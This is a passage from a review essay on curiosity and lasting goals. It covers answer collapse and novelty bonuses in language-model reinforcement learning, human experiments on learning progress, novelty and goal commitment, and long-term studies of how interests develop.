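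A model can settle on wrong answers even when the problem set is small. He et al. picked 32 problems on which the most common answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, the most common answer was wrong on all 32, and agreement was still rising. Yet the model's scores improved on two separate sets of competition problems. A model can therefore get stuck on its answers to particular problems without losing its general ability.

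### A fixed answer is not yet a pursuit

In these experiments, researchers chose the problems and gave them to the model to answer, so it never had to return to a problem unprompted, resist a distraction or finish a long-term project. An answer that reaches 99% and stays there is only an analogue of a stable goal, though surviving further learning is one part of goal persistence.

Many of these experiments use GRPO, a training algorithm that compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same problem. When all the attempts agree, they earn the same reward, so every comparison gives zero and the votes on that problem no longer change the model. The answer stays because nothing in training pushes against it. In that respect, it is also more like a habit than a motive such as the boat builder's continuing wish to finish her boat.

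### Rewards that can contradict the model

He and colleagues also tried a reward based on the model's checks of its own answers. In the game Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Given 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 22, one solution is 3 × 5 + 7. Finding an expression can be hard, but checking one takes simple arithmetic. They had the model write expressions and then judge them in response to a separate instruction. They compared the reward from these judgments with a confidence reward and with a reward from a program that scored the expressions correctly.

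Self-checking produced much higher accuracy than the confidence reward. The checks became less accurate at around step 200, as the model began to produce expressions that they wrongly accepted, but they recovered and then agreed with the true result more than half the time. True accuracy kept rising. With a version of the model already trained to follow instructions, accuracy rose from above 60% to above 80%.

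He and colleagues class this as an external reward because it rests on arithmetic, although the model itself does the checking. The classification is generous, since the base model learned with only one of the two checking instructions they tried. An independent program is a clearer example of an external reward, because it rejects a wrong expression however often the model produces it.

### Problem setters whose target moves

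He et al. describe several training systems in which one model writes problems and another solves them. R-Zero rewards its problem writer most when the solver is about 50% confident, and SQLM rewards problems that are neither too easy nor too hard. CPMobius rewards changes in the solver's performance, which is close to rewarding learning progress.

Suppose the problem writer earns 1 − 2|p − ½|, where p is the share of the solver's attempts that agree on the most common answer. An algebra problem with p = 0.5 earns 1. Once practice has raised p to 0.9 on such problems, another one earns only 0.2. If p has meanwhile risen to 0.5 on a type of geometry problem, a problem of that type now earns 1. The problem writer's target has moved from algebra to geometry, much as the robot dog's moved from biting to bashing.

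In R-Zero and SQLM, the solver learns from a majority vote over its own answers, so a single system contains both kinds of reward. The vote makes the solver more confident in its most common answers, which lowers the problem writer's reward for the same problems. If the writer's reward depends on the solver's confidence instead of its correctness, the writer moves on from a problem once the solver settles on an answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

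### Novelty bonuses for language models

A designer can also offset a self-strengthening reward with one that weakens as an answer becomes more common. EVOL-RL, described in the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), combines majority voting with a reward for solutions that differ in meaning. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) calculate how large such a bonus must be.

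The bonus for an answer is c × −log(the share of attempts that give it), where log is the natural logarithm and c sets the bonus's weight. Suppose seven of eight attempts give the leading answer and one gives another. Each of the seven earns 1 from the vote plus about 0.13c from the bonus, and the odd one earns about 2.08c. The odd answer earns more only if c is greater than 1/log 7, or about 0.514.

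Hwang and Hwang then trained a maths model on 128 problems, chosen so that the most common answer was initially wrong on half of them. They counted a problem as collapsed when at least 95% of attempts gave the same answer, and left out problems that were already close to that at the start. Without the bonus, between 66% and 79% of the problems had collapsed by step 200. With c = 0.6, at most 2% had collapsed in any of the six runs. But GRPO also divides each comparison by the spread of rewards in the group. When they added the same bonus after that division instead of before it, collapse was as common as with no bonus.

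The bonus kept correct answers among the model's attempts but didn't make them more likely to win the vote. At least one of 32 attempts was correct on 71% of problems with the bonus and 56% without it. A single attempt was correct 36.5% of the time with the bonus and 48.1% without it, because training on the vote alone had concentrated the model on its majority answers. Hwang and Hwang prove, for an idealised model of one problem, that a bonus which treats all answers alike never changes how they rank by probability. Such a bonus can still prevent the leading answer from crowding out the others.

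This bonus depends on how common an answer is now, not on how often the model has ever given it, so it does not run out as a count bonus does. An answer that becomes rare earns a large bonus again. The diversity bonus in *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) similarly compares each response with the others in its batch. Such a reward can keep a model giving a lasting mixture of answers, without settling on one or continually moving to new ones.

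Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, use a bonus that depends on the model's past solutions. A frozen random network takes the language model's internal activity during a solution as input, and a small network learns to predict its output. The prediction error is large for unfamiliar solutions and shrinks as similar ones recur. Adding this error to the ordinary reward made the model's solutions more varied, but slightly lowered its maths scores. It also damaged the model's performance on tests of general knowledge, which the ordinary reward did not measure because it checked only maths.

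To fix this, they give the bonus to a separate explorer model. They collect up to 500 of its correct solutions per round, use them to train a student model, and then train the student further for correctness alone. One round produced better maths scores than standard training for four times as many steps. The student benefits from the explorer's discoveries without being rewarded for novelty, as the new robot-arm policy benefited from the skills that Groth and colleagues saved.

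*ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gave a novelty bonus for varied correct solutions directly to the 1.7-billion-parameter model it was training, rather than to a separate model. It also let the model restart from promising partial solutions. Compared with plain GRPO, accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points on single attempts and 7 points when one correct answer in 16 attempts was enough. These gains come from both changes together, so we can't tell from them how much the novelty bonus contributed.

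### Whether varied answers amount to curiosity

Amayuelas and colleagues object to calling such methods curious. Their main example is Curiosity-Driven Exploration (CDE), a 2025 method. According to *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (2026), CDE rewards a model for responses to which it assigns low probability and for disagreement among several estimates of a response's value. Amayuelas and colleagues argue that these low probabilities show how varied the model's output is, not whether the model is learning how the world responds to its actions. That seems right, but disagreement about value is a harder case because those estimates predict a reward that can come from outside the model.

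They illustrate the distinction with two agents that investigate a new material. One generates many different hypotheses and tests them in arbitrary order. The other predicts what each possible experiment would show under each hypothesis, runs the experiment that would best distinguish between them, and uses the result to choose the next experiment. Both produce varied ideas, but only the second is curious by their standard.

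Amayuelas and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that a language model's predictions improve during a conversation, as observations accumulate in its working context. They accept this, but answer that the model does not choose its actions to improve those predictions, and that the improvement disappears with the context. The second is that reinforcement learning makes lasting changes to the model's weights. They answer that these changes usually come from separate training runs, too late to guide the agent's next action.

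Amayuelas and colleagues cite WorldLLM, a system that keeps hypotheses about its environment in ordinary language, revises them after each set of observations, and chooses actions using an intrinsic reward. Prediction error worked best as the reward, and learning progress did worse because it was hard to estimate. People still defined the environment and the kinds of hypotheses the system could form.

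They also propose a test to distinguish curiosity from habit. Among actions that are equally useful for a task, a curious agent should choose the more informative one, and this preference should disappear when the intrinsic reward is removed. A model trained by majority vote would keep giving its most common answer after the voting stopped, because the preference is already in its weights.

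## Laboratory experiments: what holds and ends human curiosity

Psychologists can't inspect a person's reward rule as they could a robot's, so they offer people several activities, pay them the same whichever they choose, and test which formula best predicts their choices. Engineers use many of the same formulas for machines, including novelty, information gain and learning progress. Over an hour or so, people's choices follow several of these signals at once, though which signals they follow varies widely from person to person. In other experiments, with money at stake, people stayed with a goal they had begun even after a better one appeared.

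### Four families of monsters

*Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) analysed data from 382 adults who played an online guessing game. On each turn, a player picked one of four families of monsters, saw one of its members, guessed which of two foods it liked and learned whether the guess was right. In the easiest family, the monsters differed in one feature, and that feature determined the food. In the next family, they also differed in a second feature, which didn't affect the food. In the hardest learnable family, the food depended on two features together. In the last family, the food was random, so players couldn't learn to predict it.

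Everyone made 15 guesses for each family and then 250 guesses with a free choice of family. The pay was $1, regardless of performance. The game told 196 players to learn as much as they could about all four families and to expect a test. It told the other 186 only to play whichever they liked. They divided their free turns as follows:

| Group | Easiest | One irrelevant feature | Two features together | Random |
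|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expecting a test | 21% | 19% | 23% | 37% |
| Free to play | 33% | 21% | 22% | 23% |

Players who expected a test spent the most time on the family that nobody could learn. Even so, 88 of these 196 players (45%) mastered all three learnable families, compared with 52 of the 186 who were free to play (28%).

To find out what guided the choices, Ten and colleagues gave each family a value that changed from turn to turn:

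U = w_PC × PC + w_LP × LP.

PC is the player's recent success with the family, measured over the last 15 guesses. LP is learning progress, the difference in success between the earlier and later parts of those 15 guesses. If a player goes from 50% correct to 80%, LP is 0.3. LP is zero for a family the player has mastered, and it averages zero for the random family. The two weights, fitted separately for each player, show how strongly each signal attracted or repelled that player.

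The formula with both signals predicted choices better than either signal alone for 71% of the players expecting a test and 74% of the others, even after a penalty for its extra weight. This is good evidence that many people keep track of whether they are improving, but weaker evidence that improvement attracts them. On a scale that made players comparable, the average weight on learning progress was only 0.08 in the free group and 0.06 in the group expecting a test, with a standard deviation of about 0.64 in both. Many players must therefore have had negative weights, so they tended to leave a family while they were improving at it. Designers of robots like Oudeyer and colleagues' dog, by contrast, make this weight positive.

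Ten and colleagues also compared players drawn mainly to learning progress with players drawn mainly to families on which they often failed. In the first group, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% in the second. Players in the second group also turned increasingly to the random family after about turn 80. These results fit the theory that a learning-progress reward protects a learner from noise. But players were not randomly assigned to these groups, and quick learners may have had more progress to follow.

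Fifteen guesses are also a small sample. If each part contains seven or eight guesses, chance alone will typically make the success rate on the random family appear to rise or fall by about 0.26. A player who followed this signal closely would often see progress where there was none.

### When to leave and where to go

Choosing to leave an activity and choosing the next one are separate decisions, and they may depend on different signals. Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2022), in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, studied both decisions in 55 students. Three cartoon characters took turns hiding behind a long hedge, and the player clicked where they expected the chosen character to reappear. One character's positions were widely scattered around a fairly stable spot. Another appeared close to its usual spot, but that spot changed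 often. The third was intermediate in both respects. Players could switch characters at any time and earned nothing for good guesses.

Poli and colleagues fitted a learning model to players' guesses and measured progress as the drop in the model's error from one turn to the next. Players were less likely to leave a character when progress was high, but the effect was small. One standard deviation more progress cut the odds of leaving by 12% (95% confidence interval 4% to 20%), which would lower a 10% chance of leaving to 9%. Novelty had no clear effect on leaving.

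Novelty mattered much more for the choice of the next character. An increase of one standard deviation in a character's relative novelty multiplied the odds of choosing it by 2.39, compared with 1.27 for expected learning progress. The effect of novelty also weakened during the game, as it would under a count bonus. A bonus of 1/√N is 0.55 larger on the first visit than on the fifth, but only 0.02 larger on the twenty-first than on the twenty-fifth.

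Poli and colleagues excluded four people who had played with only one character throughout, since they had no switches to analyse. The exclusion is reasonable for a study of exploration, but it skews the sample towards people who switch and may have removed the most persistent players.

The same research group found a similar pattern in young children. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024), 102 four-year-olds played a hiding game on a touchscreen and tended to choose characters that were more novel and offered more learning progress. Learning progress may also affect enjoyment. *Leveling up fun* (2025) reports that learning progress, expectations and success all influence how much people enjoy video games.

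An earlier experiment found no such role for progress. In *The effects of task difficulty, novelty and the size of the search space* (Baranes, Oudeyer and Gottlieb, 2014), adults could choose among 64 games. According to Poli and colleagues, the players' reports of how much they had improved did not predict which game they chose next. People may judge their progress poorly when asked, or respond to it without being aware of it. The players moved gradually from easier to harder games and liked new ones, but they repeated games much more often than they would have by chance. Baranes and colleagues interpret the repetition as a tendency to practise.

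### People and the noisy television

An agent rewarded for learning progress or information gain should eventually lose interest in a source of pure noise. *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people do. The 57 participants moved through a maze of pictures by clicking one of three discs under each. A path of six pictures led to a prize, and two other pictures were traps that sent people back towards the start. At the fourth picture on the path, one disc led into a set of 50 more pictures. Under each of these, one disc always led back to the path, and the other two led to another of the 50 at random.

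Participants had to find a prize five times. They knew the maze contained prizes of 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but the experimenters had made two of the three practically impossible to reach. After the first success, people who had found 2 francs had a reason to keep searching, while those who had found 4 francs did not.

The 2-franc group searched just as long in the last round as in the second, and spent much of that time among the random pictures. The 4-franc group explored less, but some of its members still entered the random area. Ignorance of the maze was probably not the reason, because 30 of the 57 later drew the whole path to the prize correctly.

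Modirshanechi and colleagues fitted versions of a learning model that differed only in the intrinsic reward. The version that rewarded novelty explained people's choices best, ahead of those that rewarded information gain, surprise or nothing intrinsic. They count measures of learning progress as a kind of information gain, so their result conflicts with the simplest reading of the monster and hedge games. The novelty model predicted just over 40% of individual clicks in the first round and over 60% in the fifth, compared with 33% for guessing. However, it has about 30 fitted parameters, and the researchers call it a summary of behaviour that may not match what goes on in people's minds.

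Differences between the tasks could explain some of the conflict. A set of 50 pictures takes much longer to become familiar than three cartoon characters do. The maze also offered money, which gave people good reason to look for a bigger prize in places they had seldom visited. Still, people are evidently not immune to the noisy TV problem, since the monster players who expected a test were drawn to noise too. The hedge players, however, said they liked the noisiest character least.

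A person can also score highly on a measure without pursuing it. In *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (2026), adults outscored trained agents on three intrinsic objectives, including entropy (how varied the states they reached were) and empowerment (how much control they had over what could happen next). Adults who explored more successfully also scored higher on each objective. But someone who wanted to make better tools would reach varied states and gain control too, so the scores alone cannot identify the motive.

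### Wanting to know one thing

In these games, curiosity is a preference among activities, but in everyday life it is often a desire for a particular piece of information, such as what is causing a knocking in the radiator. Psychologists call this specific curiosity. Ady, Shariff and colleagues (2022), in *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have*, reviewed research on people and other animals and identified five properties of it.

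The first is directedness. The curious person can think about the cause of the knocking without knowing what it is, and can plan how to find out, for example by turning a valve or calling a plumber. Ady and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers put a trivia question beside a lift and promised the answer in the stairwell. More people took the stairs.

Curiosity also ends when satisfied. Once the person finds a loose valve, she has no reason to find it again, whereas a rat that gets food by pressing a lever will press it again. Ady and colleagues note that theorists widely assume that satisfying curiosity ends it, but that experimenters have seldom tested this directly. They cite one exception, an experiment in which people saw a blurred picture and some of them then saw the sharp version. Those who had not seen the sharp version reported more curiosity afterwards.

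A third property, transience, means curiosity also ends when attention moves elsewhere. A person wondering about the knocking may forget it if the telephone rings. In experiments by Golman and colleagues, people who had just failed to solve a puzzle were more willing to work for the solution if they could have it immediately than if the offer came 24 hours later. Ady and colleagues call this only a partial demonstration, since the offer reminded people of the puzzle.

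Yet people seek out curiosity, a property Ady and colleagues call voluntary exposure. For example, they buy detective novels in order to wonder who did it. This property is easy to miss in a machine rewarded for surprising observations, because the same event can both arouse curiosity and reward it. In a detective novel, the murder arouses curiosity and the later naming of the murderer satisfies it, so rereading the description of the body doesn't satisfy the reader's curiosity.

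The last property, coherent long-term learning, is the most important for lasting goals. People tend to become curious about things related to what they already know. Ady and colleagues suggest that this works through individual interest, a person's tendency to return to one kind of subject because they know about it and value it. Answering a question adds to the person's knowledge and may make them value the subject more, and the interest then directs their attention to further questions. In Ady and colleagues' example, a reader finishes a novel and doesn't want to reread it, but goes straight back to the bookshop for another.

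A short-lived motive could support a lasting pursuit if it leaves behind a preference for the place where it arose. Curiosity about a narrow question ends once the question is answered, for example, but a broader interest in the bookshop where it arose lasts as long as the shop stocks new books. A count bonus doesn't leave such a preference.

There is little evidence for this last step. In one study that Ady and colleagues cite, people watched a gift card slide slowly out of an envelope and had to wait to see which shop it was for. They later rated the shop more highly than people who had seen the whole card at once. Another study found that growing knowledge had small effects on interest. Ady and colleagues present the loop between curiosity and interest as a hypothesis, and a better opinion of a shop after one experiment does not show that curiosity can lead to a lifelong hobby.

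### Pleasure that fades

Other human rewards besides curiosity also weaken with familiarity. In hedonic adaptation, the pleasure or distress caused by a change in circumstances tends to fade, as when the owner of a new kitchen is delighted at first but stops noticing it within months. A count bonus fades in a similar way, but hedonic adaptation is the fading of a feeling, which may or may not affect what the person does. The owner still cooks in the kitchen after the delight has faded.

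In the best-known study, *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (1978), Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman found that 22 lottery winners were not significantly happier than 22 people who had not won, and took less pleasure in ordinary activities. But the researchers questioned each person only once, so they could not observe anyone's happiness rising after a win and then falling back. With groups this small, they could also have missed a real difference.

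### Staying with the crabs

People also tend to stay committed to a goal, which works against fading rewards. Holton, Grohn and colleagues (2024), in *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*, measured this commitment with a fishing game. On each turn, players saw how much octopus, crab and fish they could add to a net. They earned 25 pence for each full net and nothing for a partly filled one. A net could hold only one kind of seafood, so a player who switched lost everything in it. The quantities on offer drifted from turn to turn and sometimes jumped.

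Suppose a net holds 40 units and already contains 24 of crab. Crab now yields 2 units per turn and octopus 10. If those rates continue, filling the net with crab takes eight more turns, while starting again with octopus takes four, so the player should give up the crab.

Future offers are uncertain, so Holton and colleagues wrote a program that simulated many possible futures and estimated how many turns each choice would take. They then fitted each player's decisions with

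P(switch) = 1/(1 + e^(−(β₀ + β₁v))),

where v is the number of turns that switching would save, according to the program. The player is equally likely to stay or switch when v = −β₀/β₁, and this number is the persistence bias. A player with β₀ = −3 and β₁ = 0.5 has a bias of six turns. In the crab example, where switching saves four turns, that player would switch only 27% of the time.

All 30 players in the main study had a positive bias, which grew as the net filled. As it filled, players also responded less to changes in any of the offers, but their response to a better alternative declined more than their response to a collapse in the current offer, which they still noticed.

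Holton and colleagues argue that attention causes the persistence bias. In a separate session, they flashed pictures of the three kinds of seafood for half a second between turns and asked players to click where each had appeared. Players located their current goal more quickly and accurately than the other two, although doing so earned them nothing. Players with a larger accuracy advantage for their goal also tended to have a stronger persistence bias (correlation 0.50, confidence interval 0.17 to 0.73).

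A scanner recorded the players' brain activity during the main game. Between decisions, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), an area low in the middle of the front of the brain, tracked how full the net was. Players with stronger tracking tended to have a larger persistence bias, with a correlation of 0.46.

A correlation could arise even if this area had no influence on the choices, so Holton and colleagues also tested people with brain damage. They recruited 26 patients and analysed data from 23. The four with damage at the location found in the scans had a persistence bias nearly four turns lower than the other patients, and three turns lower than healthy people of similar age. A separate search through all the damaged areas led to the same region and added a fifth patient. These five filled their nets faster than the other patients and did not choose more randomly.

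The agreement between the two methods supports a causal role for the area, but four or five patients is a very small sample, and Holton and colleagues did not preregister their analyses. The patients' success also depends on the game, in which more commitment than was optimal only cost money. Outside the game, reconsidering a goal at every step takes effort and distracts from the work, so some extra persistence may be worthwhile.

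### Progress without a penalty

In the fishing game, players who switched lost their catch, and people are known to hold on to things they have already invested in. Aenugu and O'Doherty (2025) removed that loss in *Building momentum*. Their players collected sets of seven matching tokens and chose which of three sets to work on in each round. A choice yielded a token only with some probability, for example 0.8 for one set and 0.2 for the other two. The favoured set changed every 30 rounds, but players kept the tokens from unfinished sets and could return to those sets later.

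Staying with an old set can still be sensible. If it needs one more token at a probability of 0.2, it will take five rounds on average, whereas a new set that needs seven tokens at 0.8 will take 8.75. If the old set needs two more tokens, it will take ten rounds on average, so the new set is faster.

Aenugu and O'Doherty compared the players with a program that always pursued the set it expected to complete soonest. The players pursued the set with the most tokens more often than the program did. Uncertainty about which set was currently favoured may explain some of this bias, since the players' choices improved in the second half of each block of rounds, but the bias remained there too. A model in which recent progress builds up value that lingers after progress slows fitted the choices better than the alternatives they tried. They call this lingering value momentum.

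Learning progress fades as a person masters a task, whereas accrued progress, such as how full the net is in the fishing game, is greatest just before the goal is reached. A person can therefore become more attached to a goal while learning less from it. This attachment ends when the full net is emptied and the player starts another with whatever is then available. Players were also paid for their results, so their persistence does not show that curiosity alone would have sustained it.

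### From turns to years

Short tasks work well for finding out which signal guides the next choice. Experimenters can make one family of monsters random, or make switching free, and record hundreds of decisions under known conditions. But this brevity and control make lasting pursuits hard to observe. The monster game took up to an hour, hedge players made 74 guesses on average, and a fishing net took about seven turns to fill. In each case the experimenters supplied the activities and decided when the session ended.

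Adding sessions doesn't show whether a goal lasts if each session brings a new problem. *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* (2026) followed 194 people over four online sessions of a card game, but each round used new colours and ended in a test. A more direct test would be to invite the monster players back a month later, offer them the old families alongside new ones, and pay them nothing for playing either. Neither novelty nor learning progress would explain why someone returned to a family they had already mastered.

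## Long-term studies: how human interests last for years

People return for years to activities they have already mastered. An amateur violinist may play the same sonatas all her life, and a birdwatcher may go out every Sunday to look at species he could name as a child. This tendency to return to one subject or activity over months or years, called an enduring interest, is the clearest human example of goal persistence. Psychologists have several theories of how enduring interests develop from passing curiosity, and they have followed people's interests for up to 20 years. It is still hard to tell how much of the persistence comes from curiosity and how much from skill, friends or a salary.

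### From a passing interest to an enduring one

The most influential account, from education research, is Hidi and Renninger's *The Four-Phase Model of Interest Development* (2006), which divides the growth of an interest into four phases. Suppose a boy on a school trip splits a rock and finds a fossil. His excitement is a triggered situational interest, which depends on something novel or surprising in the situation. If his teacher follows the trip with a term of lessons on fossils and he stays absorbed, he has a maintained situational interest, but it still depends on the lessons. When he starts looking for fossils at weekends with little help, he has an emerging individual interest. Years later he may have a well-developed individual interest. By then he knows a lot about fossils, values the subject, and keeps returning to it without anyone's support.

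The idea of individual interest draws on observations of small children. According to *Exploring interest in education*, a profile of Suzanne Hidi from the Ontario Institute for Studies in Education, K. Ann Renninger's early work studied children aged two to five. Their interests guided what they looked at in kindergarten, what they played with and what they remembered. So interests can direct attention very early in life, although an interest a child has at four may not last until she is ten.

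The model describes the phases but barely explains what moves a person from one to the next. Rotgans and Schmidt, in *Interest Development*, object that it gives no durations and never explains what "maintaining" a situational interest involves. They doubt that anyone can maintain one. In their view, situational interest is a need for knowledge, so it ends when the person finds out what she wanted to know. An individual interest would then have to grow from many separate situational interests, each aroused by a new problem.

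They tested this with 187 ten-year-olds in Singapore, who studied the properties of light for four weeks. Each week began with a problem. In the first, some friends are about to enter a dark cave, and one claims they don't need a torch because their eyes will adjust. The children rated their interest in the topic just before and after seeing the problem, and once a week they rated their general interest in science. On a five-point scale, general interest started at 3.43 and rose by about 0.09 a week. It rose faster in children who responded more strongly to the problems. But those children had also given higher ratings before the first problem, so a general enthusiasm for science could explain part of the link.

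A second study, with 129 children in four classes, included a comparison group. Two classes chosen at random received the problems, and in the other two the teacher gave the same information as plain statements. General interest rose by 0.03 a week with the problems and fell by 0.03 a week without them. The difference after three weeks is less than a fifth of a point. Rotgans and Schmidt acknowledge that it could have another cause, since only the children given the problems set their own learning goals. By the end, children reported reading more about science outside school, but they were no keener on a scientific career.

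Interests can last much longer than four weeks. Rotgans and Schmidt also describe a longer study, by Judith Harackiewicz and colleagues, of students in an introductory psychology course. Students who stayed interested during the course were more likely to take further psychology courses and to major in psychology. This fits the four phases, but those students may have already planned to become psychologists.

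In *The Four-Phase Model Of Interest Development*, twenty years after their first paper, Hidi and Renninger (2026) describe interest as malleable and its fluctuations as normal. They expect any typically functioning person to be able to develop an interest, and they count other people and the design of the environment among its triggers.

### How an answer can make a subject more attractive

Murayama (2022), in *A reward-learning framework of knowledge acquisition*, proposes a reward-based explanation for why the fossil collector wants to know more about fossils after each answer, even if that answer ends the curiosity that led to it. A person notices a gap in her knowledge and estimates how rewarding it would be to fill it. If the estimate is high enough, she looks for the answer. Finding it is rewarding, which makes her more likely to look for similar information in future, just as food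 makes an animal more likely to repeat what it did to get the food.

For a trivia question such as "What food will never spoil?", the process stops there. But in a larger subject, the new knowledge has three further effects. Murayama's example is a student learning multiple regression, a statistical method that relates one outcome to several factors at once. She may now wonder how its results differ from those of a related method, partial correlation, which she could not have asked before. She may also realise how much the method matters for her dissertation, which makes learning more about it more valuable to her. And she can now follow explanations she could not have followed a month ago. Each effect makes further learning more likely, and further learning strengthens the effects, in a loop that Murayama calls self-boosting.

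The claim that learning opens more gaps than it closes sounds paradoxical, so he illustrates it with a simple model. Suppose a subject consists of N pieces of information, and each is connected at random to a proportion α of the others. A gap is a connection between a piece the learner knows and one she doesn't. The kth piece she learns opens α(N − k) gaps on average and closes α(k − 1), a net change of α(N − 2k + 1). Adding these changes for the first K pieces gives the expected number of gaps:

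αK(N − K).

With α = 0.3, a small subject and a large one compare as follows:

| Pieces learned | Gaps in a subject of 10 pieces | Gaps in a subject of 100 pieces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 29.7 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 142.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 270 |
| 50 | – | 750 |
| 90 | – | 270 |
| 100 | – | 0 |

In the large subject, the learner has more open questions after ten pieces than after one, and the number keeps growing until she is halfway through. Murayama found the same early rise in simulated networks with a more realistic structure. He points out that people do not learn at random and can fail to notice gaps in their knowledge.

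The formula also implies that a subject of fixed size eventually runs out of gaps, since their number falls after the halfway point and reaches zero at full mastery. New questions can therefore sustain an interest for decades only if the subject is too big to finish or keeps growing. Suppose researchers add one piece to the subject for every piece the learner acquires after the halfway point. She then stays 50 pieces behind, and by the time she knows 100 pieces she has 1,500 gaps. Palaeontology may work like this, since people keep digging up fossils. A violin sonata has a fixed number of notes. A player can keep finding new things in it, but the model gives no reason to expect her to do so for fifty years.

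The effect on value could last longer. In a later summary, Murayama (2025) describes learning progress as an intrinsic reward that raises the value of further learning. The robot dog left each activity once progress stopped, whereas a person who has learned to value fossils in general can finish with one fossil and go on to the next. Still, if this value is an ordinary forecast of reward, it will fall once the person stops getting answers from fossils. It can sustain their interest through a month without progress, but probably not a decade.

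Murayama says he knows of no study that directly tests whether interest boosts itself over a long period. The closest evidence comes from an experiment by Fastrich and Murayama, in which students read up to ten facts about little-known countries such as Burkina Faso, rated their interest after each fact, and could stop whenever they liked. Students who began with high interest in a country became more interested as they read, until their ratings levelled off near the end. When initial interest was low, new facts raised it only a little, and students soon moved on to another country.

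Murayama takes the levelling off as a sign that ten facts form a small, closed subject. The rise is harder to interpret because he plots the ratings by when students stopped. Someone whose interest is rising has a reason to continue, so the students who read all ten facts would show rising interest even if the facts didn't generally increase it. An experimenter could avoid this by randomly choosing how many facts each student reads.

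Other findings are consistent with the loop but don't prove it. In experiments by Witherby and Carpenter, people who knew more about football were more curious about new football facts, while knowledge of cooking made no difference to their curiosity about football. Murayama, Pekrun and others found that pupils who reported more interest in mathematics in the seventh grade improved more at it over the next two years. Pupils with strong extrinsic motives showed no such long-term advantage.

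If interest does boost itself, small accidents early on could have large effects. Murayama mentions someone who happens to notice a book in a library while looking for another. That person might spend her life on the book's subject.

### Motives that outlive or change their source

The American personality psychologist Gordon Allport used the term functional autonomy for a motive that outlives its origin. For example, a man may take up running to lose weight, lose the weight within a year, and still be running twenty years later. Similarly, a fossil collector who started out of curiosity could keep collecting after he had stopped learning anything new from fossils, because his interest would no longer depend on curiosity.

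Functional autonomy is an outcome that several mechanisms could produce, including habit. Paul Silvia, whose theory Murayama describes as partly inspired by Allport, proposes that people learn from experience which activities have made them feel interested or happy, and that these beliefs lead them back to the same activities. On that account, a single boring afternoon with fossils does little to weaken a collector's interest, because the collector has already had hundreds of good ones.

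Edward Deci and Richard Ryan use the term internalisation for the process by which people come to value an activity they first did because of outside pressure. For example, a girl might practise the piano because her parents insist, and ten years later practise because being a good musician matters to her. In Murayama's summary, their theory places extrinsic motives on a scale from external regulation, where other people's rewards control the behaviour, to integrated regulation, where the behaviour expresses the person's own values and needs. People move along the scale when an activity satisfies three needs: autonomy (having a choice), competence (feeling in control) and relatedness (having the support of others).

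Deci and Ryan still class the pianist's internalised motive as extrinsic, like that of the child who does his homework because he wants a certain job. She may also enjoy practising, but that would be a separate motive. So a person can pursue something wholeheartedly for a lifetime without much curiosity about it, even if they are curious about many other things.

The accounts predict different outcomes when a subject stops producing anything new. If new questions were sustaining the interest, it should fade. A functionally autonomous motive should continue, and an internalised one should continue for as long as the person believes in the value behind it. All three accounts could be true of one person at different ages. A collector might start out curious, come to see himself as a naturalist, and end up going to the beach every Sunday out of habit.

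### Keeping one's rank and keeping one's interest

Most of the long-term evidence concerns vocational interests, which are preferences for kinds of work and related activities. Researchers usually measure them with a questionnaire based on the theory of the psychologist John Holland. *Similarity of vocational interest profiles within families* describes his six types:

| Type | What people of this type prefer |
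|---|---|
| Realistic | manual tasks and machines |
| Investigative | research and analysis |
| Artistic | creative, unsystematic activities |
| Social | informing, helping and training others |
| Enterprising | leading and influencing others |
| Conventional | orderly work with data |

Everyone receives a score for each type, and the six scores together form the person's profile.

Interests can be "stable" in several senses. Suppose three teenagers score 8, 6 and 4 out of 10 on the Realistic scale, and at thirty they score 5, 3 and 1. Their order is unchanged and the correlation between the two sets of scores is 1, but all three like machines much less than they did. If the first teenager's Artistic score was 6 throughout, her favourite type has also changed from Realistic to Artistic. *Interest change and continuity from early adolescence to middle adulthood* distinguishes five forms of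 change and continuity because interests can change and become more stable at the same time.

Rank-order stability is the correlation between people's scores at two times. In 2005, Douglas Low and colleagues combined 66 longitudinal studies that together ran from adolescence into adulthood. *Age and gender differences in Brazilian adolescents’ vocational interests* (2025) gives their main figures, shown in the middle column below. The last column converts each correlation into the chance that someone who scores above average the first time will do so again, assuming scores follow a bell curve. With no stability, the chance would be 50%.

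| Age | Correlation | Chance of still being above average |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 18 | 0.55–0.58 | about 69% |
| 18 to 24 | 0.70 | about 75% |
| 25 to 30 | about 0.80 | about 80% |

These are high figures for psychology, and Low and colleagues concluded that interests are more stable than personality traits. But in a later study, *Developmental Structure of Personality and Interests*, Hoff, Song and colleagues tested 485 young Icelanders four times between the ages of 16 and 24 and found the two similarly stable. Low and colleagues also found lower stability over longer intervals, so the figure for people in their late twenties is not a forecast for the next thirty years.

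Average interest scores change little with age. In 2018, Kevin Hoff and colleagues combined 49 longitudinal studies of 20,639 people aged about 11 to 42. Across all six types, average interest fell by 0.11 standard deviations in middle school, rose by 0.08 in high school, and hardly changed after that. Conventional interests fell the most, by 0.30 in middle school. Social, Artistic and Enterprising interests rose slightly over the whole period. Low's *Patterns of Mean-Level Changes in Vocational Interests* (2009) found that the same three types, along with Investigative interests, increased between the ages of 12 and 24.9.

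An average can stay flat while individual scores change. If half a class gains two points and the other half loses two, the average stays the same. Schultz, Connolly and colleagues found the opposite pattern in *Vocational interests across 20 years of adulthood*, with strong rank-order stability among adults whose average scores changed.

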